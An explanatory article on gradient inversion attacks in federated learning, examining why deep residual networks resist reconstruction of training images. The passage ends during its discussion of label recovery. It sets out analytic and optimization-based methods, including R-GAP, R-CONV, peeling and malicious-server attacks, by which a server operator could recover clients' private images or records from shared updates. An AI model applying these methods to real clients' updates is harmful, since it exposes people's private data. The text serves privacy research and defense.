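# Gradient inversion attacks: recovering training images from shared gradients, and why deep residual networks resist them

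## Shared gradients and the networks they come from

A gradient inversion attack reconstructs training data from the gradients or other model updates computed from it. The attack matters mainly for federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train one model together, each keeping its own data and sending only updates to a coordinating server. If the server's operator can reconstruct a photograph or scan from an update, keeping the data local protects it much less than it appears to. Researchers have often managed this with small image networks but have often failed with deep residual networks, a family of image models in wide use since about 2016.

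Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory. In two "SoK" (systematization of knowledge) surveys at the same 2025 security conference, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) count gradient inversion among the most critical threats to federated learning, while Du and colleagues (2024) conclude that it poses a limited threat to practical systems. The disagreement stems partly from which network, training procedure and attacker one has in mind.

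### One round of federated training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output on an example gets further from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights.

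The gradient depends on the example as well as on the weights, so it can leak information about the example. It contains one number for each weight. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the Google paper that introduced federated learning, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained a digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 weights on images of 28 by 28 pixels. A gradient from one such image holds more than 2,000 numbers for every pixel. An attacker therefore has no shortage of numbers to work with, but many of them may carry the same information, so the count does not prove that anyone can recover the image.

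In each round, the server sends the current weights to a random fraction of the participants, or clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns it. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and applies the result to the shared model.

McMahan and colleagues described two versions of the client's job. In FedSGD, client k computes a single gradient gₖ, averaged over its nₖ local examples, and the server moves the weights from w to

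w′ = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ,

where n is the total number of examples and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The client could just as well take the step itself and return the new weights wₖ = w − η gₖ. That hides nothing from a server operator who knows η, since (w − wₖ)/η gives the gradient back.

In FedAvg, a client takes many gradient steps before sending its weights to the server. A client with nₖ examples that makes E passes over them in batches of B takes E·nₖ/B steps. In one preliminary test, McMahan and colleagues trained on 600 images in batches of 50 for 20 passes, or 240 steps. The server can still subtract the old weights from the new, but the difference now combines 240 gradients, and the client computed all but the first at intermediate weights that the server never received. This complicates inversion, although FedAvg was designed to save communication. It cut the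 number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronized gradient descent.

The same paper contains an early discussion of privacy, in which McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never hold more information than the raw data and will generally hold much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't rule out an update that reveals a client's only photograph. They also gave an example of an update that leaks private data. If the model's inputs are word counts, a weight attached to a word the user never typed is multiplied by zero, so its gradient is zero, and the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user did type. They expected the sum of many gradients from a convolutional image network to be harder to attack, but added that attacks were still possible.

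### What the server's operator knows

Most work on gradient inversion assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the training protocol while its operator tries to learn private data from what it receives. The operator knows the architecture, the loss function and the weights, which the server sent out, and receives the client's update. The operator can therefore run the same network on any candidate image, compute the gradient that image would have produced and compare it with the real one. Most attacks are based on this comparison.

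Experiments often give the attacker more help. Valadi, Åkesson and colleagues (2025), in *From Research to Reality*, a study whose 2026 revision changed some of the findings of the August 2025 version, assume that the attacker knows the correct label of each image. The revision argues that an attacker can usually work out the labels from the update, as long as the update does not mix several examples of one class. The study also switches off dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes some activations, and lets the server see each client's update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum over clients, would prevent this, and differential privacy would add noise to what the server still sees. Valadi and colleagues therefore describe their results as the unprotected worst case. These assumptions strengthen negative findings, because an attack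 that fails with so much help is unlikely to succeed with less.

A malicious server breaks the protocol by altering the model or the training procedure so that updates leak more. For instance, it may send out weights that make a single example dominate part of the gradient. Clients who inspect what they receive may notice the change. A successful attack of this kind shows what the altered network leaks, but it is poor evidence about the network the participants meant to train. Whether an ordinary residual network resists inversion should therefore be tested in the honest-but-curious setting.

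### From LeNet to the residual network

Zhu and colleagues published the first gradient inversion attack of this kind in 2019. Their public code targeted LeNet, a small network that Yann LeCun and colleagues designed to read handwritten digits. LeNet and its relatives need only a few kinds of layer.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath. It uses the same weights everywhere, and each grid yields one map of responses, called a channel. A nonlinear activation function is then applied to each response, because without it stacked layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The usual choice today is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero; the LeNet in Zhu's code used the sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. Pooling shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest value, or the average, of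 every small patch, which discards some information about position. Fully connected layers come near the end, and each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

The digit network of McMahan and colleagues follows this pattern. It has two 5-by-5 convolutions, with 32 and then 64 output channels, each followed by 2-by-2 pooling. Next come a fully connected layer of 512 units with ReLU and an output layer. These sizes put about 97 percent of the weights in the 512-unit layer, so the gradient of a small convolutional network can be mostly the gradient of a single fully connected layer.

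Simply stacking more layers makes a network hard to train. Kaiming He and colleagues got round this with the residual block, which computes

y = x + F(x).

Here x is the block's input and F is a short stack of layers, typically two or three convolutions with normalization and ReLU between them. The path that carries x straight to the addition is the skip connection. Where a block changes the spatial size or the number of channels, the skip path usually contains a small convolution so that the two terms have the same shape. The derivative of y with respect to x is the identity plus the derivative of F. During training, the error signal travels backwards from the loss and can reach the early layers through these identity terms instead of only through a long product of derivatives. ResNet-18, the smallest of the common versions, chains eight such blocks, then averages each channel over all spatial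 positions and passes the averages to one fully connected layer.

Residual networks also rely on batch normalization, which steadies training by rescaling each channel. It subtracts a mean μ from every activation a, divides by the standard deviation and applies two trainable numbers, γ and β:

γ · (a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training μ and σ² come from the current batch, so one image's activations depend on the other images beside it; at inference the layer uses stored averages instead, and which of the two a client uses turns out to matter greatly to an attacker.

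ResNet-18 therefore differs from LeNet in depth, normalization, skip connections and pooling, and experimenters usually give it larger or more varied images as well. An attack's success on LeNet and failure on ResNet-18 does not show which of these differences is responsible. Only experiments that change one component at a time can test whether it is the skip connections, for which residual networks are named. Valadi and colleagues concede in their 2026 revision that several of their comparisons between architectures do not meet this standard.

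### Judging a reconstruction

Researchers mostly report three scores for how closely a reconstruction resembles the original. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared difference between pixels, in decibels, and higher is better. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the two images window by window on brightness, contrast and the correlation of their pixel patterns. Identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a network pretrained on image recognition and measures the distance between the internal activations, so lower is better.

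Each of these measures of similarity can mislead. If a photograph's pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.2, a flat gray rectangle of the same average brightness has a mean squared error of 0.04 against it. That gives a PSNR of about 14 decibels, although the rectangle reveals only the photograph's average brightness. A perfect copy shifted sideways by a few pixels can still score badly. A pretrained network may rate a sharp picture of the wrong face above a blurred picture of the right one, although only the blurred picture shows who the person is.

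The 2026 revision of Valadi and colleagues' paper shows that a reconstruction can have a higher SSIM score but less recognizable content. In an attack on ConvNeXt-T, a modern image classifier, the reconstruction scored 0.343 but contained only weak traces of color and no discernible object. An attack on one version of ResNet-18 scored only 0.054, yet its reconstructions kept recognizable content. The images in the two experiments differed in resolution, which accounts for some of the gap. But the mismatch also appeared when the attacks used the same small images. Two versions of ResNet-18 that differ only in the order of their layers scored 0.040 and 0.041 under different variants of the attack, and the reconstructions with the higher score had no recognizable content. Valadi and colleagues therefore judged success by eye as well as by SSIM, which made their assessment partly subjective.

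In *SoK*, a study of data reconstruction attacks on image models, Wen, Liu and colleagues found no consensus on how to formally define such an attack or which metrics to use to measure its quality. What counts as a leak also depends on the image. A name printed in the corner of an X-ray covers so few pixels that it barely affects any average over the image, but it may be the most private information there.

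All three scores also require the original, which a real attacker does not have. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing attacks have no built-in way to certify that a reconstruction is correct. An attacker can look at a reconstructed image or text and judge whether it is plausible, but cannot do this with a row of numbers. This has contributed to an impression that tabular data are less vulnerable, which the paper disputes.

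### A hospital pilot in Sweden

Researchers on gradient inversion cite a Swedish case involving tabular data as a reason for their work. In autumn 2022 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, on a plan to train a shared model by federated learning. The model was to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. According to IMY's final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the data would consist of values such as sex (woman), age (68) and length of stay (three days). Each provider would train locally for an agreed number of passes and send its weights to a central server, which would combine them and send the result back. The providers used no real patient data during the project.

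IMY had to decide whether this exchange would disclose one provider's patient data to the other. It could not rule this out, because the local weights might retain personal data, and it named two ways to extract that data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker tries to recreate training records by feeding the trained model an invented patient and adjusting the values until the predicted probability of readmission approaches 1. The attacker then takes the result as a likely training record.

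Model inversion differs from gradient inversion in what the attacker starts with. A gradient inversion attacker has an update that a client computed on particular records and tries to recover those records, while a model inversion attacker has only the trained model and may reconstruct a patient who is typical of some prediction but never existed. IMY considered a model inversion attack by the other hospital, which would have the shared model and its own patient data, rather than an attack by a server operator who intercepts updates. The providers thought such an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY's *English Summary* calls it possible, "albeit cumbersome", and warns against applying the conclusion to other forms of federated learning.

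The finding still had legal weight, because disclosing patient data requires a legal basis and Swedish law generally keeps such data secret. In their August 2025 version, Valadi and colleagues write that, as a result of the review, the project was not extended. One of them works at AI Sweden, the national AI center that supported the pilot, so the account may well be first-hand. They also write that IMY saw a risk of exposure through gradient inversion, though that was not one of the two attacks IMY named.

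A Swedish government inquiry into privacy technology revisited the pilot in *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026). It noted that the participants had not combined federated learning with any other protective technique, and that doing so might have changed the conclusion. A follow-up study, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, tried two such combinations on standard textbook models. One used differential privacy and the other used homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The study judged the encryption promising. Of the 23 public bodies that answered the inquiry's survey in autumn 2025, only two used federated learning.

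## Computing an input exactly from one layer's gradient

The server's operator can sometimes recover a client's image with a single division. This works at a fully connected layer with a bias, whatever layers come after it. *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2021) credits the observation to Phong and colleagues (2018) and extends it to convolutional networks. Because the division and its extensions are exact where they apply, they also show fairly precisely where a residual network obstructs recovery.

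### One division

Let x be the input to a fully connected layer with weights W and biases b. Its j-th output is zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. Write δⱼ for the error signal at that output, the rate at which the loss L changes with zⱼ. Raising the weight Wⱼᵢ slightly raises zⱼ by xᵢ times as much, while raising the bias bⱼ raises zⱼ by the same amount. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂Wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · xᵢ and ∂L/∂bⱼ = δⱼ.

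The client sends both numbers, and the first divided by the second is xᵢ. The attacker doesn't need the label or any image prior.

For an input of three pixels, (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), and an error signal of 0.5, the weight gradient is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input. Every output with a non-zero error signal provides a copy of the input this way, so an attacker can average the copies if the gradients are noisy.

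Zhu and Blaschko point out that removing the bias prevents the division. But the weight gradient is still the image multiplied by an unknown number, and *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) shows that an attacker who has already worked out the later layers can compute that number and so recover the image.

With a second image in the batch, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient returns a mix of the two images, because the client adds their gradients together. Suppose the second image is (0.8, 0.4, 0) and its error signal is also 0.5. The weight gradients add up to (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) and the bias gradients to 1, so the division returns (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), the average of the two images. If the second error signal is −0.25 instead, the sums are (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.25, and the division returns (−0.4, 1.2,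 0.8). This is twice the first image minus the second, and −0.4 and 1.2 are not valid pixel values. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them gives the same results, because the batch size cancels in the division.

In general, the division returns a weighted sum of the images in which the weights add up to one, though some may be negative. Bouros and Liavas (2026) call this an affine combination and base an attack on it in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*.

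### Why a convolution needs more equations

Because a convolution reuses its weights at every position, even a single image gets mixed up with itself. Consider a row of four pixels and a filter with two weights, w₁ and w₂, which produces three outputs. The gradients of its weights are

∂L/∂w₁ = δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + δ₃x₃ and ∂L/∂w₂ = δ₁x₂ + δ₂x₃ + δ₃x₄,

and the bias gradient is δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃. Dividing now gives a weighted average of three overlapping patches. As far as the division is concerned, one image passing through a convolution is a batch of patches.

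An attacker who knows the three error signals has two equations for four unknown pixels. If the attacker also knows the filter's three outputs, each adds an equation, such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = z₁, for a total of five. One is redundant, because the outputs weighted by the error signals have the same total as the gradients weighted by w₁ and w₂. The remaining four are generally just enough to determine the four pixels.

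R-GAP, short for recursive gradient attack on privacy, applies this idea to a whole network. It solves for the input of the last layer and works back towards the image:

1. The attacker computes the error signal at the output. For a two-class network without biases that uses ReLU or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of zeroing them), multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding up gives the same total at every layer. With the logistic loss, this total is −μ/(1 + e^μ), where μ is the network's output, with its sign flipped for one of the two classes. The attacker solves for μ.
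2. Dividing the last layer's gradient by the error signal gives that layer's input.
3. This input is also the output of the layer below. The attacker undoes the activation function, carries the error signal back through the known weights, and writes down the layer's output equations and gradient equations as one linear system.
4. Solving the system by least squares gives the input of that layer. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the solution is the image.

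Step 1 sometimes has two solutions. The second corresponds to a scaled copy of the image that produces exactly the same gradient. Zhu and Blaschko call this copy twin data. In their example, the twin is a much fainter version of the same picture.

### The rank condition

Step 4 recovers a layer's input exactly if the system has as many independent equations as the input has entries, meaning its rank equals the size of the input. This must hold at every layer. A fully connected layer meets the condition whenever some error signal is non-zero. A convolution may or may not meet it, depending on its design.

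Zhu and Blaschko tested the condition on color images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values. A first layer with three 4-by-4 filters has 2,523 outputs and 144 weights, which gives 2,667 equations, 405 too few. A fourth filter raises the total to 3,556, which is 484 more than needed. They attacked both networks by gradient matching, which searches for an image that reproduces the observed gradient. The mean squared error was about 0.06 with three filters and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with four. They also added a 500-unit fully connected layer to the three-filter network, which raised its weight count from 2,667 to 1.26 million. The reconstructions did not improve, which shows that a gradient with more entries does not make up for missing equations close to the image.

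Shortfalls deeper in the network matter less. A layer that turns 3,072 pixels into 3,364 outputs cannot produce every combination of outputs. The outputs must satisfy 292 relations, which help determine the next layer's input. Zhu and Blaschko include such relations in their index of an architecture's risk, but R-GAP cannot use them because the activation function makes them non-linear. A search such as gradient matching uses them automatically. On a six-layer network that met the rank condition, R-GAP had a mean squared error of 0.010 on the CIFAR-10 image set, against 0.050 for gradient matching. After Zhu and Blaschko narrowed one layer so that recovery depended on the inherited relations, R-GAP's error rose to 1.4, while gradient matching's stayed at 0.053.

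Meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. Each layer's solution feeds into the next system, and a badly conditioned system magnifies small errors, so errors can grow larger over a longer chain of layers. R-GAP's error on LeNet was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ with the original sigmoid and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with leaky ReLU, which made the systems better conditioned.

### A score for whole architectures

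Chen and Campbell turned the rank condition into a security metric. For a network M with d convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one, they define

c(M) = Σᵢ [(d − i + 1)/d] · (rank(uᵢ) − nᵢ),

where i runs from 1 to d, uᵢ is the matrix of layer i's equations and nᵢ is the number of values in its input. The score is zero if every layer meets the rank condition and negative otherwise. A more negative score is supposed to mean a safer network. Shortfalls near the image get more weight, on the reasoning that later layers are unlikely to make up for information lost at the start.

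They tested the metric on eight networks with two to four layers, no pooling and the invertible activation tanh, using two CIFAR-10 images. R-GAP recovered both images almost perfectly from the two networks that scored zero. Another network had a single convolution with six 4-by-4 filters and a stride of 2, so the filters move two pixels at a time and produce about a quarter as many outputs as a stride of 1 would. This layer has 1,638 equations for 3,072 unknowns, and 36 of the equations are redundant, one for each pairing of the filters. The network scored −1,470, and R-GAP's mean squared error was 0.035.

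The ordering does not hold for the deeper networks. The network with the lowest score, −6,211, had four layers and leaked more than another four-layer network that scored −2,772. Chen and Campbell's own attack, which corrects each of R-GAP's solutions by gradient matching, had errors of 0.014 on the first and 0.061 on the second. The inherited relations probably explain this. In the network with the lowest score, the first layer expands 3,072 pixels into 12,544 outputs, which gives 9,472 relations, enough to cover the second layer's shortfall of 9,316. The other network gains 2,328 relations, too few to cover its shortfall of 3,965. Chen and Campbell left the relations out because they considered them redundant once all layers are solved together, and because adding them had helped very little in their tests.

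Their metric also gave the same value before and after training, although reconstructions from trained networks were generally worse. It is best read as a partial description of an architecture, and they present it with similar caution. They left applying it to residual networks for future work.

### R-CONV and the problem of ReLU

R-GAP has to undo each activation function, but it cannot undo ReLU where the output is zero, since any negative number could have produced that zero. Each zero leaves the attacker with one fewer output equation. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a method called R-CONV. Carrying the error signal backwards requires only the slope of the activation function, which for ReLU is 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere. R-CONV divides at the first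 fully connected layer, carries the error signal back to the convolution below, and solves for that convolution's input from the gradient equations alone.

Each gradient equation involves only one channel of the input, so the attacker can solve for each channel separately. Solving for a channel of H by W values requires at least HW/K² filters of size K by K. An image of 32 by 32 pixels requires 41 filters of size 5 by 5. An image of 224 by 224 pixels requires 1,024 filters of size 7 by 7, the size used in ResNet-18's first layer, but that layer has only 64. For large images, Eltaras and colleagues therefore return to output equations in the early layers, which again requires an invertible activation function.

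Eltaras and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 images, using R-GAP's six-layer network and a version of it with fewer filters. R-CONV averaged a mean squared error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ and a running time of 2.5 seconds, while R-GAP averaged 0.0056 and 232 seconds. These averages include runs with ReLU, which R-GAP's design handles badly, so they exaggerate its disadvantage on networks with invertible activations. R-CONV also worked after the researchers cut the last convolution from 128 filters to 3, which supports their claim that gradient equations carry more of the information in later layers than earlier work had assumed.

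The high-resolution version was nearly perfect at 64 by 64 pixels and somewhat worse at 112 by 112. A third version separates small batches by assuming that a single image dominates each class's error signal. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it recovered all 8 images from a batch of 8, 24 from a batch of 32 and 32 from a batch of 48. The server was honest-but-curious in every case. However, all five networks were versions of LeNet or the six-layer network, and in all of them the fully connected layer receives the last convolution's output directly. Eltaras and colleagues suggest pooling, particularly max-pooling, as a defense.

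### Where the recursion stops in a residual network

The same counting applies to the standard ResNet-18 with a 224 by 224 pixel color image. The table treats each layer separately and leaves out the skip connections, the inherited relations and the equations lost to ReLU.

| Layer | Unknown inputs | Outputs | Weight gradients | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 7 by 7, stride 2 | 150,528 | 802,816 | 9,408 | +661,696 |
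| Max-pooling, stride 2 | 802,816 | 200,704 | none | −602,112 |
| Convolutions in the first two blocks | 200,704 | 200,704 | 36,864 | +36,864 |
| First convolution of block 3, stride 2 | 200,704 | 100,352 | 73,728 | −26,624 |
| First convolution of block 5, stride 2 | 100,352 | 50,176 | 294,912 | +244,736 |
| First convolution of block 7, stride 2 | 50,176 | 25,088 | 1,179,648 | +1,154,560 |
| Average pooling | 25,088 | 512 | none | −24,576 |

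Most of the convolutions have more equations than unknowns, but the recursion starts from the bottom of the table and fails there. Division at the fully connected layer exactly recovers 512 numbers, each the average of one channel over 49 positions. These pooled features may reveal a good deal about what the image contains, but the attacker has only one equation for every 49 unknowns when trying to recover the values before pooling.

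R-CONV's workaround doesn't help. The attacker can pass the error signal back through the averaging by giving each of the 49 positions 1/49 of its channel's signal. To pass it back through the preceding ReLU, the attacker must know which positions were positive. The attacker can tell this from the average only when it is zero, which means none of them were.

Even if an attacker got past the pooling, the next obstacle would be the addition in a residual block. The block outputs x + F(x), and the recursion recovers only the sum, not the two terms. The addition passes the error signal back unchanged to both branches, so the only difficulty is separating the sum into x and F(x).

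Zhu and Blaschko worked out when the input can be computed exactly for a simplified block without activation functions or normalization. Suppose the block computes x₂ = W₁x₁ and then f = W₂x₂ + x₁. The attacker, who knows f and the gradient of W₂, solves for x₂ and then subtracts W₂x₂ from f to get x₁. By their count, this works if the number of outputs in f plus the number of weights in W₂ is at least the size of x₁.

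Under this condition, the narrow middle of the block no longer limits recovery, because the skip connection carries the full x₁ to the output. Without it, x₁ would have to pass through x₂, and a bottleneck with few channels could lose part of it. Zhu and Blaschko conclude that a skip connection over two or more layers can restore rank that the layers alone would lack. A skip connection over a single layer makes no difference, because it only changes the weight matrix from W to W + I.

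They say the same about blocks that reduce resolution, such as block 3 in the table. Its second convolution has 147,456 weights, which by their formula is enough to cover the first convolution's shortfall. But the formula holds only if the skip path carries x₁ unchanged. In the usual ResNet-18, that skip path contains a 1-by-1 convolution with a stride of 2, which uses only a quarter of the positions, so the subtraction would not return all of x₁.

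Zhu and Blaschko used gradient matching, not R-GAP, in their experiments on residual networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-101). Cutting a skip connection that mattered for the rank made those attacks less accurate. Their paper is sometimes relevant to the claim that residual networks resist inversion, but it does not support the idea that skip connections are the reason. The skip connection's addition is an obstacle to one particular algebraic procedure, but in terms of rank, the connection can make more of the input recoverable.

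### Separating whole batches

Plain division fails when a unit's gradient mixes several images from a batch, but ReLU can prevent this mixing. When a unit's ReLU outputs zero for an image, that image adds nothing to the unit's gradient because no error signal passes back through the ReLU. If only one image in the batch activates a unit, division at that unit recovers the image exactly.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this to images that share every unit they activate with other images. Suppose one unit responds only to image A, a second to A and B, and a third to B and C. The attacker recovers A from the first unit's gradient, runs it through a copy of the network to compute its contribution to the gradient, and subtracts that contribution, which leaves only B in the second unit's gradient.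 Subtracting B's contribution then exposes C. The same kind of peeling decodes Luby transform codes, which rebuild a message from mixed fragments. Subtracting a wrong image would corrupt every later step, so the attacker first computes the bias gradient each candidate would produce under every possible label, and rejects the candidate if none matches the observed gradient, as happens when the candidate is a mixture of several images.

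In the passive version of this attack, the attacker does not modify the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested it on a randomly initialized two-layer network whose first layer is fully connected, with 1,000 units. With batches of 128, it recovered 95 percent of ImageNet images and all CIFAR-100 images. At the same batch size, the rate fell below their headline range of 94 to 100 percent on CIFAR-10 (67 percent) and on the handwritten digits of MNIST (under 2 percent). The rate also falls quickly as batches grow, reaching 17.5 percent for ImageNet at 256. Peeling needs some images that activate rarely used units, and these images tend to be unusual, such as very dark photographs. In one batch of 256, it removed 61 images over five passes, then stopped because no unit was activated by exactly one of the remaining images.

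Bouros and Liavas also assume an honest-but-curious server. Each unit's weight gradient, divided by its bias gradient, is an affine combination of the layer's inputs, so with enough units the attacker can compute the affine subspace that contains all the inputs. The attacker can then restrict a gradient-matching search to that subspace. For 8 images of 3,072 values each, this cuts the unknowns from 24,576 to 56. Bouros and Liavas derive the method for fully connected networks, where the first layer's subspace contains the images, and also adapt it to convolutional networks. They report substantial improvements in certain settings and found that moderately overestimating the batch size did little harm.

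These two attacks are more relevant to a participant who trusts the server to follow the protocol, but a ResNet's layout limits both. A ResNet has only one fully connected layer. Peeling could at best isolate the pooled features of individual images there, and any subspace recovered would be of pooled features too. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi list convolutional first layers as future work.

### Servers that alter the model

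The operator of a malicious server can choose the biases to control how many images activate each unit, instead of relying on images to activate separate units by chance. When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the biases this way, without auxiliary data, recovery from ImageNet batches of 300 rose from 12 to 98 percent.

Diana and colleagues go further with a verifiable attack that takes several rounds. The server gives every unit in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, which divides the space of possible inputs into parallel slices. Subtracting the gradients of neighboring units leaves only the contributions of records in the slice between them. In the next round, the server cuts the occupied slices more finely, and it uses an algebraic test to identify slices that hold a single record. Diana and colleagues tested the attack on the first layer of a three-layer fully connected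 network. It recovered all 2,048 of a client's income data records within 11 rounds and produced no false ones. An earlier method by some of the same researchers needed 20 rounds, even with helpful knowledge of the data. Diana and colleagues leave more complex architectures to future work.

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the network closest to an ordinary image classifier. Besides a four-layer fully connected network, it tests a four-layer convolutional network whose fully connected layers follow the convolutions, as is usual. The malicious server sets the fully connected biases so that images separate, and division then gives the activations entering that layer. From these, the attacker looks for the image with the simplest frequency description that would have produced them, much as JPEG describes a photograph with a few coefficients. On ImageNet, the reconstructions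 had an average PSNR of 105 decibels at a batch size of 32 and 42 decibels at 256. An earlier attack that normally inserts its own layer, adapted to leave the architecture unchanged, reached about 17 and 15 decibels.

To recover pixels from activations, the server has to alter the convolutions. It gives the first one random weights and sets the later ones to pass their input through unchanged. Gong and colleagues explain that this is necessary because their method treats everything before the fully connected layer as roughly linear. With ordinary random weights, that approximation was acceptable for one convolutional layer but broke down with two or more. In a ResNet, convolutions that only passed the image along would leave it to be average-pooled, so the fully connected layer would receive only each channel's average.

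Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi write that malicious-server attacks are often easy to detect because they change the architecture or leave conspicuous parameters, and Bouros and Liavas note that clients who audit the model may expose them. These are judgments rather than measured detection rates, but the published attacks partly support them. ARES and the verifiable attack both give every unit in a layer identical weights, whereas ordinary initialization draws weights at random, so a client could find the duplicates by comparing rows. Diana and colleagues assume that clients do not check. They also argue that their attack is harder to notice than its predecessor because the server can keep updating the model between rounds and give the later layers realistic-looking weights. This kind of audit would not protect against the passive version of peeling, because clients receive exactly the model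 they expect.

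## Searching for an image that reproduces the gradient

Pooling and ReLU are hard to invert but easy to compute, so an attacker who cannot solve for the image can search for it. Gradient matching starts with an image of noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until the gradient it produces resembles the one the client sent.

### The search step by step

Write g for the observed gradient and ∇L(x, y) for the gradient, with respect to the weights, that an image x with label y would produce. The attacker then runs a short loop:

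1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run x through the network and compute its gradient ∇L(x, y).
3. Measure the distance D between this gradient and g.
4. Differentiate D with respect to every pixel of x.
5. Move each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces D.
6. Go back to step 2, several hundred to tens of thousands of times.

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas this loop holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Most versions also add a penalty R(x) for images that look unnatural, so the attacker minimizes

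D(∇L(x, y), g) + λ · R(x),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Step 4 needs second derivatives, because the gradient in D is already a derivative. If D is the squared Euclidean distance (the sum of the squared differences between entries), its derivative with respect to the pixels is

2 Jᵀ (∇L(x, y) − g).

Here J is the input-gradient Jacobian. Its entry for weight i and pixel k is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂xₖ, the rate at which the i-th gradient entry changes as the k-th pixel changes. For ResNet-18 and one color image of 224 by 224 pixels, J would have more than 11 million rows and 150,528 columns. Software avoids computing J in full by backpropagating through the gradient computation. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) reports that each update takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

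A model with one pixel x and one weight w illustrates the search. The loss is ½(wx − 1)², with w = 1. The gradient with respect to w is then (x − 1)x, and its derivative with respect to x, J, is 2x − 1. If the client's pixel is 0.8, the observed gradient is −0.16. A guess of 0.6 gives −0.24, and the derivative of the squared distance is 2 × 0.2 × (−0.08) = −0.032, so the search raises the pixel until it reaches 0.8. A guess of 0.4 also gives −0.24, but there J is −0.2, so the search lowers the pixel until it reaches 0.2, where the gradient is also −0.16. The search can therefore match the gradient exactly with the wrong image, and which image it finds can depend on the starting noise.

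ReLU makes the search harder because it has a corner at zero. Its second derivative does not exist there and is zero everywhere else. J does not vanish, because each weight gradient is the product of an activation and an error signal, and both can still vary with the pixels. But when a change in the pixels switches a unit on, the unit's error signal jumps from zero to some other value, and so does the gradient. This creates small jumps in the distance D that cannot be detected from its derivative on either side. The sigmoid has no corner, and all its derivatives are smooth.

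### Deep Leakage from Gradients

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) used the simplest version of the loop, with squared Euclidean distance and no penalty R. It also treated the label as unknown. A label can't be adjusted in small steps, so the method gave each class an adjustable score, turned the scores into probabilities, and optimized the scores together with the pixels.

They tested the attack on handwritten digits, small photographs, house numbers and faces. The mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four image sets, against more than 0.2 for an earlier attack that used a generative network. An error below 0.03 is weak evidence of a good reconstruction, since the flat gray rectangle described earlier has an error of only 0.04. The recovered images are better evidence, and they look almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. Digits on plain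 backgrounds were the easiest to recover, and faces took more iterations.

The network in these experiments was nominally ResNet-56, but Zhu and colleagues had replaced ReLU with the sigmoid and removed the strides. They said they made both changes because the attack needs a twice-differentiable network. That is a good reason to replace ReLU but not to remove strides, since a convolution is equally smooth with or without them. Removing strides does give a layer more outputs, which makes its input easier to recover according to Zhu and Blaschko's equation counts. The weights were random in every experiment, although Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack could happen at any time during training. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the residual networks people actually train.

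Their choice of optimizer also depended on smoothness. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the objective from its recent steps and uses the estimate to choose the next one. The slope of this objective already contains second derivatives of the loss, so its curvature involves third derivatives, and with ReLU these higher derivatives are discontinuous.

A batch of N images produces the same averaged gradient in any order, so the search has N! equally good solutions. Zhu and colleagues thought this made it hard for the optimizer to find a consistent direction. Updating one image at a time made the search converge, but the attack still worked only for batches of up to 8 images and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

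### Reading the label from the last layer

Optimizing the label together with the image often produced the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the attacker can simply read it from the gradient. A classifier's last layer gives each class i a score zᵢ, which softmax turns into a probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If c is the correct class, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_c. Its derivative with respect to a score is

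∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 for the correct class, and pᵢ for every other class.

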